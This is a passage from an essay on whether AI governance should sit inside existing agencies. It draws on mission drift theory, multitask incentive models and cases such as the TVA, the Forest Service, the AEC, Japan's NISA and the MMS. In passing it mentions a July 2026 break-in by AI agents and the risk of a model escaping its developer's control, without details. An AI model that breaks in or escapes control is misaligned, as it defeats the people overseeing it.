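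A third influence comes from the outside groups whose support every host needs, such as legislators, client industries or professional bodies. The host gives them a say in return, and the new task usually has fewer supporters than the old one. Laurence O'Toole and Kenneth Meier tested this part of Selznick's argument in *Desperately Seeking Selznick* (2004), using five years of performance data from 500 Texas school districts. They concluded that managers' dealings with outside groups can bias an organisation towards its better-off clients. This is broader evidence than a single case can give, but a correlation between contacts and results cannot show who influenced whom.

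An agency's oldest task often sets its standard for good work. Wilson defined an organisation's culture as a "persistent, patterned way of thinking about the central tasks" and the relationships within it. He expected staff to give less energy to tasks outside that culture, and agencies to resist new tasks that seem to threaten it. J. Edgar Hoover, for instance, kept the FBI out of drug enforcement for decades, partly because he feared the work would corrupt its agents. Hoover may have been right, but a legislature that had assigned drug enforcement to the FBI because it already had good investigators would have had trouble getting the work done. Even a willing agency has to divide its effort between old and new duties, and budgets and promotion rules affect the split.

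In *Leadership in Administration* (1957), Selznick explained why such habits are hard to change. Over time people come to value an organisation "beyond the technical requirements of the task at hand". A laboratory's staff may care about what kind of laboratory it is, and will defend that even when the job changes. Marya Besharov and Rakesh Khurana, in *Leading Amidst Competing Technical and Institutional Demands*, take from Selznick the view that a leader has to both meet technical demands and protect an organisation's values. So the attachment that makes staff resist a new AI task also makes them do the old one conscientiously, and a government can't easily remove their resistance without making them less conscientious.

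### Layering and conversion

Adding a task to an old institution also changes its rules. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen named several forms of slow change in *Beyond Continuity* (2005), and James Mahoney and Thelen refined the list in 2010. In layering, legislators add new rules to old ones that stay in force. In conversion, people keep the old rules but use them for new purposes. Thelen's main example of conversion is German vocational training. An 1897 law strengthened small craft businesses, partly to counter the labour movement, but decades later trade unions were helping to run the training system that grew out of it.

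New York's AI office is clearly a case of layering. Applying old statutes to AI harms is harder to classify. A consumer agency that punishes a fraud committed with a cloned voice is pursuing its original purpose, so this is not conversion. If the agency used its power over deceptive advertising to decide which models a company may train, that would be conversion.

These writers use "drift" in a different sense, to describe rules that stay the same while the world changes around them. A minimum wage, for example, loses value if nobody raises it with prices. The fixed computing thresholds in AI law can drift in this way. Mission drift is a change in a body's work, and it can happen even when nothing outside the body changes.

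Mahoney and Thelen predict that the form of change will depend on whether defenders of the existing rules can block a new law and on how much room officials have to interpret the rules.

| | Little room to interpret | Much room to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders can block change | Layering | Drift (in their sense) |
| Defenders cannot block change | Replacement of the old rules | Conversion |

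Congress gives opponents many chances to block a bill, so the scheme suggests that AI offices will be created inside existing departments more often than as new agencies. The three plans before Congress in December 2026 fit this pattern, since all of them use the Commerce Department. This is weak evidence for the scheme, because the wish to save money would produce the same result.

Layering can also change the host. Streeck and Thelen point out that a new layer may grow faster than the old core and draw support away from it, as private pensions can do to a public scheme. If money and public attention keep moving towards AI, New York's bank supervisors may have more reason to worry than the AI office in their department, although most discussions of hosting are about the risk to the office.

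### The March of Dimes and the World Bank

Franklin Roosevelt founded the American charity now called the March of Dimes in 1938 as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis. It raised money for polio patients and research, including Jonas Salk's vaccine, which a large trial showed to be effective in 1955. The vaccine's success left the foundation with little of its original work to do, but it still had a national network of volunteers. The sociologist David Sills, who studied them in *The Volunteers* (1957), thought their attachment to the organisation would help it take up a new cause. In 1958 its leaders announced that it would turn to birth defects, arthritis and virus diseases, and it later settled on the health of mothers and babies.

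This was redirection, since the people who ran the charity chose the new goal openly and had largely achieved the old one. Something may still have been lost. Tens of thousands of people were living with paralysis, and polio's most effective fundraiser now had other priorities. Donors who had given money for polio had no vote on the change. But this is a weak case against letting institutions change their purpose, because the alternative was to dissolve an organisation that knew how to raise money and run medical research, and then perhaps build another for birth defects.

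The World Bank is much harder to classify. Its founders set it up in 1944 to finance reconstruction and development. By the end of the century it also worked on health, education, the environment, corruption and legal reform, overlapping with UNESCO and the World Health Organization. Jessica Einhorn, a managing director of the Bank until 1998, criticised this growth in *The World Bank's Mission Creep*, a 2001 essay in Foreign Affairs. In a passage quoted by Global Policy Forum, Einhorn complained that the Bank had adopted "an unachievable vision" of conquering poverty when it needed an "operational mission". Einhorn also thought it "strains credulity" to call such a complex organisation manageable.

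The Bank's expansion was probably mission creep, with some drift in the total. The governments that own the Bank requested or approved many of these tasks, so each addition looks like a decision, but it is hard to find a point when anyone voted for the whole. The Bank's founding articles require it to consider only economic matters and to stay out of members' politics. In 1990 its general counsel, Ibrahim Shihata, advised that this did not rule out work on how countries are governed, so far as it affected their economies. That is close to a textbook conversion, because the articles stayed the same while the work done under them grew.

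The wider mission can also reasonably be defended. Rueger's *From Reluctant Champion to Development Ringmaster* treats it as a product of the Bank's experience with the narrower one. A dam does little for a country whose officials steal the revenue, and a lender that notices this and starts to work on corruption has learned something. If so, the Bank lost focus but came to understand its original task better. Einhorn's own remedy became more drastic in a 2006 article, which proposed closing the Bank's main lending arm for middle-income countries and concentrating on poorer ones. IDEAs, a network of development economists, criticised the article. Even if every new task was sensible when the Bank took it on, together they may have been too much.

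### The argument from drift

The case against hosting AI governance in older institutions runs roughly as follows.

1. A hosted body depends on its host for money, staff or approval.
2. Hosts pull dependent bodies towards the work they already do and the supporters they already have.
3. AI governance is easy to pull off course, because its goals are vague and few outsiders could tell that it had moved.
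4. The altered work protects the public less well.
5. A separate body would drift less.
6. Governments should therefore not add AI governance to existing institutions.

A hosted body depends on its host by definition, though the degree varies a great deal. The claim that hosts reshape the task has good support. The Special Competitive Studies Project predicted such pressure for an AI office, and there are older cases besides the TVA. Burton Clark, a sociologist who built on Selznick's ideas, studied the adult schools run by the Los Angeles school system in the 1950s. They were a marginal part of a system built for children, and their funding depended on attendance, so administrators ended up offering whatever courses would fill a room. These cases show that drift happens and how, but they don't show how often, because sociologists tend to write books about organisations that went astray rather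 than offices that quietly did their job for decades.

Selznick and Clark's idea of precarious values is useful for the claim about AI. These are aims that an organisation holds only weakly, because nobody has defined them well or because the people who care about them have little standing. "Make sure that advanced AI is safe" fits the description. A narrower task, such as requiring a laboratory to run a fixed set of hacking tests on every covered model within 30 days, fits less well because an outsider can count the tests. The premise is therefore stronger for judgments about acceptable risk than for routine testing. A government could weaken the premise by writing a more exact mandate, but tests that suited last year's models may then miss what this year's can do.

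The learning reply disputes the claim that altered work is worse work. Some apparent drift occurs because a body learns that its founders misunderstood the problem. Few people writing an AI mandate in 2023 foresaw anything like the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, and an office that kept to its original list of risks would have been of little use. Even the TVA has defenders on this point. Asterisk's *The First Prophet of Abundance* treats the grass-roots ideals in Lilienthal's writing as a flattering account of self-interested compromises, but still finds a lesson in the TVA's actual practice about how to deliver public works that inspire confidence. The TVA might not have survived to build those works without its farm allies.

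The reply that a changed task reflects learning is right in general, but a host can use it to excuse nearly any change. Two checks help to tell learning from excuses. The first is whether the body told those with authority over its mandate what it had learned and asked them to approve the change. The World Bank passes this check for many of its tasks, but the TVA's informal bargain with the colleges fails it, because the bargain worked only if nobody stated it openly. The second is whether the change suits the host's existing staff and supporters, because changes that always favour the work a host prefers probably don't come from learning.

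The reply about separate bodies weakens the argument more, because it removes the comparison that the conclusion depends on. The TVA was a new federal corporation with its own board and statute, not an office inside an old department, and it became the largest electric utility in the United States although electricity was only one of its six purposes. The World Bank and the March of Dimes also had their own boards. A separate body still has to recruit from existing professions and find supporters, and a young one may need allies more urgently than an old one.

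A defender of separation can answer that the TVA drifted most where it handed work to older institutions, and that it built its own dams extremely well. That is a fair reading of Selznick, but it supports a narrower conclusion, that the danger lies in depending on people who want something else, whether they are inside a parent department or outside it. Selznick's remedy was to give those who look after a precarious value enough autonomy to establish it before they have to bargain with everyone else. A 2013 essay in Shelterforce, a community development magazine, applied these ideas to local housing groups. It added that no leader lasts forever, so the protection has to be part of the organisation's structure, but it also argued that the organisation's borders should stay open to outside influence. *On Sustaining Research Agendas* (Hirsch, Baol and colleagues, 2015) reports that Selznick,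 in a talk fifty years after the TVA book, warned against letting cooptation compromise too many of an organisation's goals, which allows for some compromise.

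## How budgets, careers and measurement favour the older task

Selznick attributes drift to outside allies and to staff who prefer their old work, but a new task can lose out without either. Even if an agency's head believes that AI matters and no company influences the agency, the head must still divide limited staff hours and answer to legislators who can see some results much more easily than others.

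### The multitask model

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who hires a worker to do several tasks. Attention to any task takes effort, and the worker chooses how much to give each one. The employer sees only imperfect measures of the results and pays a wage that rises with those measures. The paper's main example is a school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, which measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking.

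When the principal can measure only the first of two tasks, the best bonus rate for it is:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what the principal gains from slightly more effort on each task, r is the agent's aversion to risk, and σ₁² is the error in measuring the first task. The C terms describe how quickly effort becomes burdensome to the agent. C₁₂ is positive when the tasks compete for the agent's attention. The bonus should then be smaller, because it draws effort away from the task that can't be measured. If that task is valuable enough, the best bonus can be zero, even when the tests are perfectly accurate and higher scores are worth having. When C₁₂ is negative, effort on one task makes the other easier, so a bonus for the measured task helps both.

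In a simpler version, a homeowner hires a builder. The homeowner can check whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure care or courtesy, and the builder can freely shift attention between punctuality and the other two. If the homeowner offers any bonus for punctuality, the builder will attend only to finishing on time. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks, so a fixed wage works better.

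Promotions, budgets and hostile hearings act as rewards and penalties for civil servants, even though their salaries are mostly fixed. These incentives tend to depend on what legislators can see, so fixed salaries may not protect a new task.

Holmstrom and Milgrom then asked how an employer should divide many small tasks between two identical workers. They concluded that only one worker should be responsible for each task. One should get the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and the other should get those that are hardest to measure, with weak incentives. The employer can then reward measurable work without drawing effort away from the rest.

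This supports separating some AI work from a host's older duties, but it means dividing tasks by how easy they are to measure rather than by subject. Routine tests of AI models would be grouped with other routine testing, and someone else would judge unfamiliar risks.

Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that their model "caricatures the problem of how jobs are constructed". It lets the employer group tasks in any way and leaves out tasks that help each other. Their supporting evidence also comes from business. Electronics firms, for example, were more likely to employ their own sales staff rather than independent agents when individual sales were hard to measure. That fits the theory, but a legislature has much cruder ways of rewarding an agency than a firm has of paying a salesperson.

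### A worked example

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. An agency has T units of staff time. It spends x on its old task and y on a new one, so x + y = T. Its head divides the time to maximise

a√x + b√y

where a and b stand for the credit the head gets for each task. The square roots mean that the first few inspectors on a task add more than the hundredth. At the best division, moving a little time from one task to the other gains nothing, so a/(2√x) = b/(2√y), and therefore x/y = (a/b)².

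Let a = 3 and b = 1. The old task earns three times the credit, but it gets nine times the staff.

| Staff time (T) | Old task (x) | New task (y) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 200 | 180 | 20 |
| 500 | 450 | 50 |

Doubling the agency gives the new task only ten more units. To bring the new task to 50 units by growth alone, the legislature has to pay for 400 extra units, and 360 of them go to the old task.

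None of this is a failure if the public also thinks the old task is three times as important as the new one. But if the public values them equally, with both weights at 3, it would want a 50–50 split of the original 100 units. That split is worth 42.4 on this scale, while the head's 90–10 split is worth 37.9. The agency's total value is about 11% lower, but the new task produces less than half of what it would have produced with 50 units. A review of the agency's overall performance could easily miss the new task's shortfall.

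### What ring-fencing changes

Ring-fencing means reserving money or staff for one task so that the host cannot move them to another. In the example, a legislature could add 40 units to the original 100 and reserve 50 for the new task. The old task would keep its 90, at a tenth of the cost of relying on growth. The multitask model supports such rules because an employer who cannot reward a task directly can still restrict the activities that compete with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that this is why bureaucracies have so many rigid rules.

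Ring-fencing does not change the credit the head gets for each task. If the head has 100 units and must reserve 50 of them, a little more time on the old task would still earn three times as much credit as the same time on the new one. The head therefore still has a reason to get round the reserve by relabelling old work as AI work or by sending the AI office weaker staff. If those staff are half as productive, their 50 units produce only as much as 25 normal ones. A reserved budget also cannot make the head recruit a good director quickly or defend an unwelcome finding. The reserve can become the most that AI work ever gets, and it stops the agency from moving people in a real emergency.

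A very small AI body may be better off inside a host, even one that neglects it, because it can share the host's lawyers, payroll and secure computers. Suppose a separate body would spend 20 units on these, while a host with an existing budget of 100 units would give a tenth of its total budget to AI work. If the legislature adds 30 units, the separate body would have 10 left for AI work and the host would provide 13. If it adds 50, the separate body would have 30 left and the host would provide only 15.

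Shared knowledge can reverse the result. Suppose each unit of work on the old task also advances the new task as much as half a unit of dedicated work. The head would then put all 100 units into the old task, and the new one would still get the equivalent of 50. Two separate agencies with 50 units each that share nothing would do no better on the new task and much worse on the old one. If the overlap is a tenth instead of a half, the new task gets the equivalent of only 10 units.

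The older task and AI governance probably overlap a lot when an aviation regulator checks a flight system that uses machine learning, because knowledge of aircraft failures is useful for both old and new equipment. They probably overlap little when a bank supervisor has to judge whether an unreleased model could escape its developer's control. Nobody has measured the overlap in either case.

### What an AI office can count

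An AI office can count the standards it has published, the models it has tested and the filings it has processed, but not the disasters it has averted. A year without a serious incident may mean that the office did well or that there was little danger. Its head can show a budget committee that every developer registered on time, but can hardly show that someone read a developer's risk summary with enough suspicion.

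Other regulators already have this difficulty. In a review of James Q. Wilson's *Bureaucracy*, the policy consultant davekasten cites the book's example of American workplace inspectors. They concentrated on minor safety breaches that were clear and easy to write up, and paid less attention to more important health hazards that were hard to measure.

Wilson sorted agencies by what their managers can observe. Law & Liberty's *Competency in Administration* describes three of the types. A "production" agency such as the Social Security Administration sends out cheques that anyone can count. Outsiders cannot easily follow the daily work of a "craft" agency such as an army in wartime, but they can see whether it wins. In a "coping" agency such as the State Department, even the results are hard to judge. Wilson's fourth type, the "procedural" agency, fits AI testing best, because managers can watch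 staff carry out a test but cannot see whether it prevented any harm. Managers in such agencies therefore tend to supervise the procedure closely.

A separate AI agency would face the same pressure. Moving AI work out of an existing institution stops it from competing with aircraft certificates or bank examinations, but within the new agency, tests will still compete with judgments that can't be counted.

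Some failures are very visible, however. Wilson's book mentions that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is reluctant to approve drugs whose side effects might bring public denunciation. Patients who suffer because a good drug arrives late are less likely to know whom to blame. An AI office that licensed models would face similar pressure to be cautious, perhaps too cautious. An office that only receives reports would share less of the blame for a disaster, so its host may have less reason to staff it well than if it could refuse licences.

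### Timber and careers in the Forest Service

Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applied the multitask argument to government and concluded that an agency will tend to do too little on "secondary goals", which are hard to measure and get in the way of its main work. Biber claims this can happen even if the staff share Congress's goals and no industry has captured the agency. Congress cannot be sure of the staff's motives, so it relies on performance measures, which distort the agency's work.

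Biber's main case is the US Forest Service. Congress created it around 1900 to protect watersheds and supply timber. A 1960 law added recreation, grazing and wildlife to its purposes, and a 1976 law added more specific duties to protect soil, scenery and the variety of species. Yet the Service kept increasing timber production through the late 1970s and 1980s, often with substantial harm to the environment.

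Timber was easy to count, and supervisors judged field staff by whether they met their timber quotas. Most recruits were foresters, trained to see a well-managed stand of timber as good work. Wildlife was much harder to measure. In the mid-1980s, one researcher estimated that tracking yearly changes in a single bird species in one national forest could cost more than $1 million a year. Biologists warned in the 1970s that logging threatened the spotted owl, but the Forest Service was slow to collect information about it.

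An agency could solve the problem by finding better measures, but Biber thinks many will not, partly for career reasons. Government often pays less than private employers, so agencies attract and keep people by offering a clear mission. Staff whose work is hard to measure also have trouble showing a future employer that they did it well. An engineer who spends two years assessing AI risks that never materialise may have less to show a promotion board than a colleague with a record of completed certifications.

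The Forest Service had other reasons to favour timber, as Biber acknowledges. Members of Congress from timber districts pressed it to cut more, and part of its budget came from timber sales. It may simply have obeyed the people who controlled its money. But Congress never repealed the wildlife and recreation goals, and obeying the appropriations committees doesn't fully explain why the Service was so slow to gather information. Timber production fell sharply after lawsuits over the spotted owl, and spending on wildlife research rose. By then the Service had also begun to hire from a wider range of professions. The case is good evidence that an older task can dominate for decades after a legislature adds new ones, but it cannot show how much measurement contributed.

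### Larger budgets or freedom from rivals

So far we have assumed that the agency's head has to accept the new task. Whether a head would want AI work depends on what he or she is trying to get.

The economist William Niskanen thought that heads of government agencies want larger budgets. He set out this theory in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), and it became the 1971 book *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*. Salary, reputation, power and the ability to make changes all tend to rise with an agency's total budget, so even a public-spirited head has reason to enlarge it. An agency also offers the legislature all its work for a single sum, to accept or reject as a whole. It can therefore expand past the point where extra work is worth its cost, as long as the whole package still seems worth buying. In Niskanen's numerical example, a competitive industry would produce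 100 units and an agency about 167. The early version of the theory assumes a passive legislature, but the book later allows for legislators who pursue their own interests, according to The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013).

Wilson thought agency heads care most about autonomy, meaning freedom from rivals and outside interference. As davekasten recounts, the Agriculture Department tried to give away the food stamp programme, which made up two-thirds of its budget, and the armed services accepted smaller budgets in return for less Pentagon supervision. The Social Security Administration disliked having to decide who was disabled enough for benefits. It missed its deadlines and morale collapsed, although its staff had willingly worked nights and weekends to serve pensioners.

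The two theories predict different responses to some offers of AI work:

| Offer to the agency | A head who wants a larger budget | A head who wants autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| New money for familiar work, with no new supervision | Accepts | Accepts |
| New money for work that invites rivals or close supervision | Accepts | Resists |
| No new money, but the work keeps a rival out of the agency's field | Declines | Accepts |

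Only the second and third offers can distinguish them. Good evidence would include what an agency requests before the president settles the budget, whether it lobbies to move the AI work elsewhere, and whether it will take the work without funding when another agency wants it. Public testimony is weaker, because agency heads usually have to support the president's plans.

Wilson's examples are hard to reconcile with the idea that every agency maximises its budget, but they are selected cases and don't show how often agencies turn money down. The first direct test of Niskanen's theory, *Budget Maximizing Governmental Agencies* (1981), found that existing research on government spending and employment supported neither of the two sets of predictions it examined. In Wilson's account, executives also want more than autonomy. The Regulatory Review's *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (2012) describes them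 as both guarding their territory and struggling for resources.

Niskanen replied in *Getting Down to Details*, his review of Wilson's book in *Reason*, that the economic theories describe the general relationship between governments and agencies, while Wilson explains why particular agencies differ, which would make the two complementary. This is a fair defence, but a government choosing a host for AI work needs to predict what one particular agency will do, which is Wilson's subject. Niskanen later revised the theory so that officials maximise the part of the budget they can spend as they like. That version is closer to Wilson's, and it implies that a host would find ring-fenced money much less attractive than ordinary money.

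An agency's eagerness to take on AI is therefore weak evidence that it will do the work well. It may want the budget, or it may want to keep a competitor out and then leave the office half staffed. davekasten used to think that governments should meet new threats with existing agencies because speed mattered. Wilson's cases of agencies resisting unwanted jobs made davekasten less sure of this. davekasten's review suggests that threats such as superintelligent programs may require new agencies that want the work, but it offers no way to persuade Congress to create them.

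### Biber's remedies

Biber compares several ways in which a legislature can protect a secondary goal.

| Remedy | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Congress makes the decision itself | The 1964 Wilderness Act lets only Congress designate wilderness areas | Congress's time |
| Split the agency | Congress divided the immigration service into three agencies in 2002 | The new agencies must coordinate |
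| Change the agency's procedures and staff | A 1970 law requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects | New staff may have little influence |
| Let another agency comment | Wildlife agencies advise the energy regulator on dam licences | The regulator may ignore them |
| Let another agency set binding limits | The Endangered Species Act protects rare species from other agencies' projects | Delay and lawsuits |

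Splitting tasks between agencies works best when the tasks can be done separately. Biber thinks it would be silly to have separate agencies for logging, mining and recreation on the same land. They would need a fourth to settle their disputes, and it would inherit the original conflict. A similar problem would arise if one agency approved an aircraft and another approved the machine-learning system that flies it. A frontier model that is not yet part of any product is much easier to regulate separately.

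Under the 1970 law, the National Environmental Policy Act, agencies were producing about 500 full environmental statements and 50,000 shorter assessments a year by 2002. Biber thinks the staff hired to write these documents may have mattered more than the documents themselves, because biologists brought different professional values into agencies full of engineers and foresters. But some agencies kept these specialists away from important decisions or paid contractors to do the writing. An order requiring every regulator to assess AI risks could fail in the same way.

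Biber considers binding limits the most effective remedy when private citizens can enforce them in court, as they did over the spotted owl. This would be harder to do for AI. Environmental groups could find out where the Forest Service was selling timber, but outsiders cannot sue over a dangerous test result that a company and a government laboratory keep secret. Strong limits can also cause deadlock. When the Port of Oakland wanted to expand, several agencies, each with a single goal, could veto the dredging, and years of reviews and lawsuits failed to settle the matter.

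The choice is difficult because combining tasks in one agency and separating them both have drawbacks. Lee (2019) argues that an agency with a "core mission" must either neglect its other duties or have Congress assign them elsewhere, and that both options are harmful. Christopher Carrigan's *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) found that American agencies with more programmes performed worse, but the formal model in his *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) showed that competing missions can still belong together when the tasks need coordination.

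### Agencies that share a field

If several agencies govern AI, someone has to coordinate their decisions. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) examines how American agencies handle fields that Congress has divided among them. It opens with President Obama's joke that the Interior Department is in charge of salmon in fresh water and the Commerce Department in salt water.

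Freeman and Rossi argue that merging the agencies will not solve the problem. Congress has lasting reasons to divide authority, and divided agencies can bring different expertise and check each other's work. A merger can also move the conflict inside the combined agency, whose head then has to divide staff between the tasks, as in the worked example.

They recommend coordination instead. The weakest form lets one agency consult another if it wishes. A law can require this consultation, require a public reply, or forbid the first agency to act without the second's consent. Agencies can also sign agreements about who does what, or write a single rule together, as the environmental and road safety agencies did for cars' emissions and fuel economy. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work, based a formal recommendation on the study.

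A duty to reply in public looks especially useful for AI. If an AI testing centre warned that a model made fraud much easier, the consumer protection agency would have to publish a response. Legislators could then see whether anyone had acted on the warning, and the centre would not need power over the agency. For tests involving classified information, the agency could send its reply to a congressional committee instead.

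Freeman and Rossi also want presidents to lead the coordination, since the White House is well placed to make departments cooperate. That may be efficient, but a president who can coordinate the testing of AI models can also discourage findings that embarrass the administration. Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, worries instead that coordination required by Congress can make it less clear who is accountable and give ordinary executive agencies some of the insulation from the president that independent commissions have. Shah regards this as a problem for the president's control of the executive branch, though people who want AI findings protected from the White House might welcome it.

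Coordination also uses staff time. An AI office with ten employees that must consult a dozen sector regulators could have few hours left for testing models. Freeman and Rossi recommend that the government fund consultation and track the total resources it takes. Without such funding, a duty to consult would take time from the office's other work, probably the parts that are hardest to measure.

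## Agencies told both to promote an industry and to make it safe

All three plans before Congress would put an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, which also has the job of helping American companies grow. The department would then have competing mandates, where doing more of one job means doing less of the other or doing it worse. A safety regulator sometimes has to delay a product or make it more expensive, and officials who promote the same industry have reason to resist.

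Promoting an industry can conflict with making it safe, because companies start paying the cost of a new rule within months, while the accident it might prevent may be decades away. The two jobs don't always conflict, since a bad accident can ruin an industry and an agency promoting its long-term growth should therefore want good safety rules. Governments have given both jobs to one agency, often because the people who understood a new technology were already working to develop it.

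### Nuclear power in the United States

Congress set up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946. A 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies and made the AEC responsible for both encouraging the industry and regulating its safety. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History*, the regulators tried to protect the public without imposing requirements heavy enough to hold back the industry's growth. The AEC also built nuclear weapons, and it gave regulation less money and attention than either weapons or promotion.

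The conflict was clearest in a dispute over emergency cooling. If a large pipe breaks in a reactor, pumps must get water to the fuel before it melts. In small-scale tests around 1970, much of the water never reached the simulated core. The AEC issued interim rules in 1971 and began public hearings on them in January 1972. Engineers from its own laboratories testified that they doubted the evidence behind the rules. The division that developed new reactors also paid for safety research, so regulators who wanted a test had to ask the developers for it. That division had moved money from safety work to a new design, the fast breeder.

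Political pressure and a damaged reputation, rather than a reactor accident, ended the AEC. The hearings hurt its reputation, and so did a 1971 court ruling that it had not properly applied the new law on environmental review. The AEC had given its regulatory staff their own director in 1961 and moved them to a separate site in 1963, but critics wanted more separation, and in 1973 the AEC itself asked for a full legal split. The oil crisis that year gave politicians another reason to break it up, because they wanted one agency to concentrate on new sources of energy.

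President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and two new agencies replaced the AEC on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and promotion and became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

The NRC inherited its regulators from the AEC. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. President Carter's commission on the accident concluded that some of the old promotional attitude had survived at the NRC, which had at times put the industry's convenience before safety. Four years with safety as the agency's only task had not been enough to change how the staff understood their job. The NRC became much stricter after the accident, so the accident may have changed its conduct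 more than the 1974 law did. But an agency that still promoted nuclear power might have responded less strongly.

### Japan's regulator inside the industry ministry

Japan kept the two jobs together for much longer. From 2001, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated reactors as part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between the agency and the rest of the ministry, so an inspector who obstructed the ministry's energy policy might soon be working for the people in charge of that policy.

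The ministry had shown sympathy for the power companies well before the disaster. In 2000 an engineer reported a cracked component at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and regulators passed the engineer's name to the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO). NISA later asked power companies to arrange friendly questions at public meetings about a controversial reactor fuel.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to Fukushima Daiichi, and three reactors melted down. TEPCO, the plant's operator, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could rise above 15 metres at the site, but gave the figure to NISA, the nuclear safety regulator, only four days before the disaster. TEPCO therefore bears some of the blame, but NISA had known since 2006 that a wave higher than the plant's ground level could knock out all its power, and had not made TEPCO prepare for one. A parliamentary inquiry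 in 2012 called the accident man-made and blamed collusion among the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

According to Carrigan's doctoral thesis, *Structured to Fail?* (2012), the Japanese government planned in August 2011 to merge NISA with an advisory safety commission and move the combined agency to the Environment Ministry. Parliament went further and made the new regulator legally independent of ministers. The Nuclear Regulation Authority, which opened in September 2012, is a five-member commission attached to the Environment Ministry. The law also restricts its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power.

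The new authority made every reactor meet stricter standards before it could restart. In November 2024 it refused a restart for the first time, because the owner of the Tsuruga plant could not rule out an active fault under the reactor. But it had made a concession in February 2023, when its members voted four to one for a plan that moved the limit on reactors' working lives from the nuclear safety law to one that the industry ministry administers. The dissenting member objected that no new scientific finding justified the change.

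### Offshore drilling and the Deepwater Horizon

The US Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982. MMS leased the federal seabed to oil companies, collected the money they owed on oil and gas, and regulated the safety of their drilling. In fiscal year 2008 it collected more than $23 billion, including revenue from drilling on land.

It had few safety inspectors for the amount of drilling. Around 2010 some 55 inspectors covered about 3,000 offshore facilities in the Gulf of Mexico, roughly one for every 54, while five inspectors covered 23 facilities on the Pacific coast. Applications for drilling permits in the Gulf had risen from 1,246 in 2005 to 2,136 in 2009, and companies were moving into deeper water with equipment the inspectors did not know well. The staff of the presidential commission on the disaster criticised the inspectors' out-of-date training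 and their closeness to the industry, as Government Executive reported in *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010).

The conflict also affected who made decisions inside MMS. *Why Agencies Fail*, an essay on the agency that draws on New York Times reporting, explains that the law gave the lead engineer the power to approve drilling plans, so environmental scientists who wanted a change had to persuade that engineer. The statute called for both "expeditious and orderly development" of offshore oil and gas and environmental protection, and the engineers were closer to the development aim.

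The department's inspector general also found that employees who sold the government's share of oil had accepted meals, trips and parties from the industry between 2002 and 2006. Inspectors at the Lake Charles office in Louisiana had gone on hunting and fishing trips with companies they inspected. Splitting an agency would not end friendships between inspectors and oil workers. One Lake Charles employee explained that the two groups had grown up in the same towns and that some had been friends all their lives.

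On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers, and more than four million barrels of oil spilled into the Gulf. The commission President Obama appointed, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, traced the blowout to avoidable mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean. It also found that federal oversight had not kept pace with the move into deep water. Its co-chairman Bob Graham said "our regulators were consistently outmatched", as KUNC reported in *Oil spill commission regulators were outmatched* (2011).

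Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered MMS divided into three on 19 May 2010, before the commission reported its findings. The Department of the Interior's *OCS Safety Oversight Board Report* cites the order. A revenue office opened that October. The leasing and safety bureaus separated a year later, because their work was so closely connected that officials needed much longer to divide it.

The commission wanted to go further, with a safety regulator that had more political autonomy and technical expertise and paid enough to attract good engineers. The division left many old weaknesses in place. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the new safety bureau had made only limited progress in improving its investigations and enforcement.

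### Carrigan's doubts about the offshore case

Carrigan thinks the usual explanation of the MMS failure is mostly wrong. Until 1982, two other Interior agencies divided the work. The Bureau of Land Management sold offshore leases, while the Geological Survey supervised them and collected the money. The Survey's scientists collected it badly, and an official inquiry put the government's losses at several hundred million dollars a year. The two agencies also duplicated some work, left other work undone and fought over jurisdiction. Auditors and members of Congress therefore welcomed the decision to combine offshore leasing and supervision in one agency, the MMS. Critics who called for splitting the MMS in 2010 were asking for something close to the arrangement that had failed before.

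Revenue collection does not seem to have crowded out safety at the Minerals Management Service (MMS). If it had, MMS should have been good at collecting revenue, but Congress and auditors directed most of their criticism at the revenue staff, while the offshore staff won awards. The two groups also had little to do with each other. In 2008, 56% of the agency's accounting and budget staff worked in Colorado and fewer than 1% in Louisiana, where 69% of its engineers and investigators worked. Auditors complained that the groups shared too little information, and the groups' computer systems were not fully linked.

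Critics also pointed out that Congress let MMS keep some of the rent it collected on leases, which seemed to reward it for pleasing oil companies. Carrigan replies that the money came only from leases that were not yet producing oil, and that Congress fixed the amount in advance. An inspector who approved a new well would, if anything, have reduced this income.

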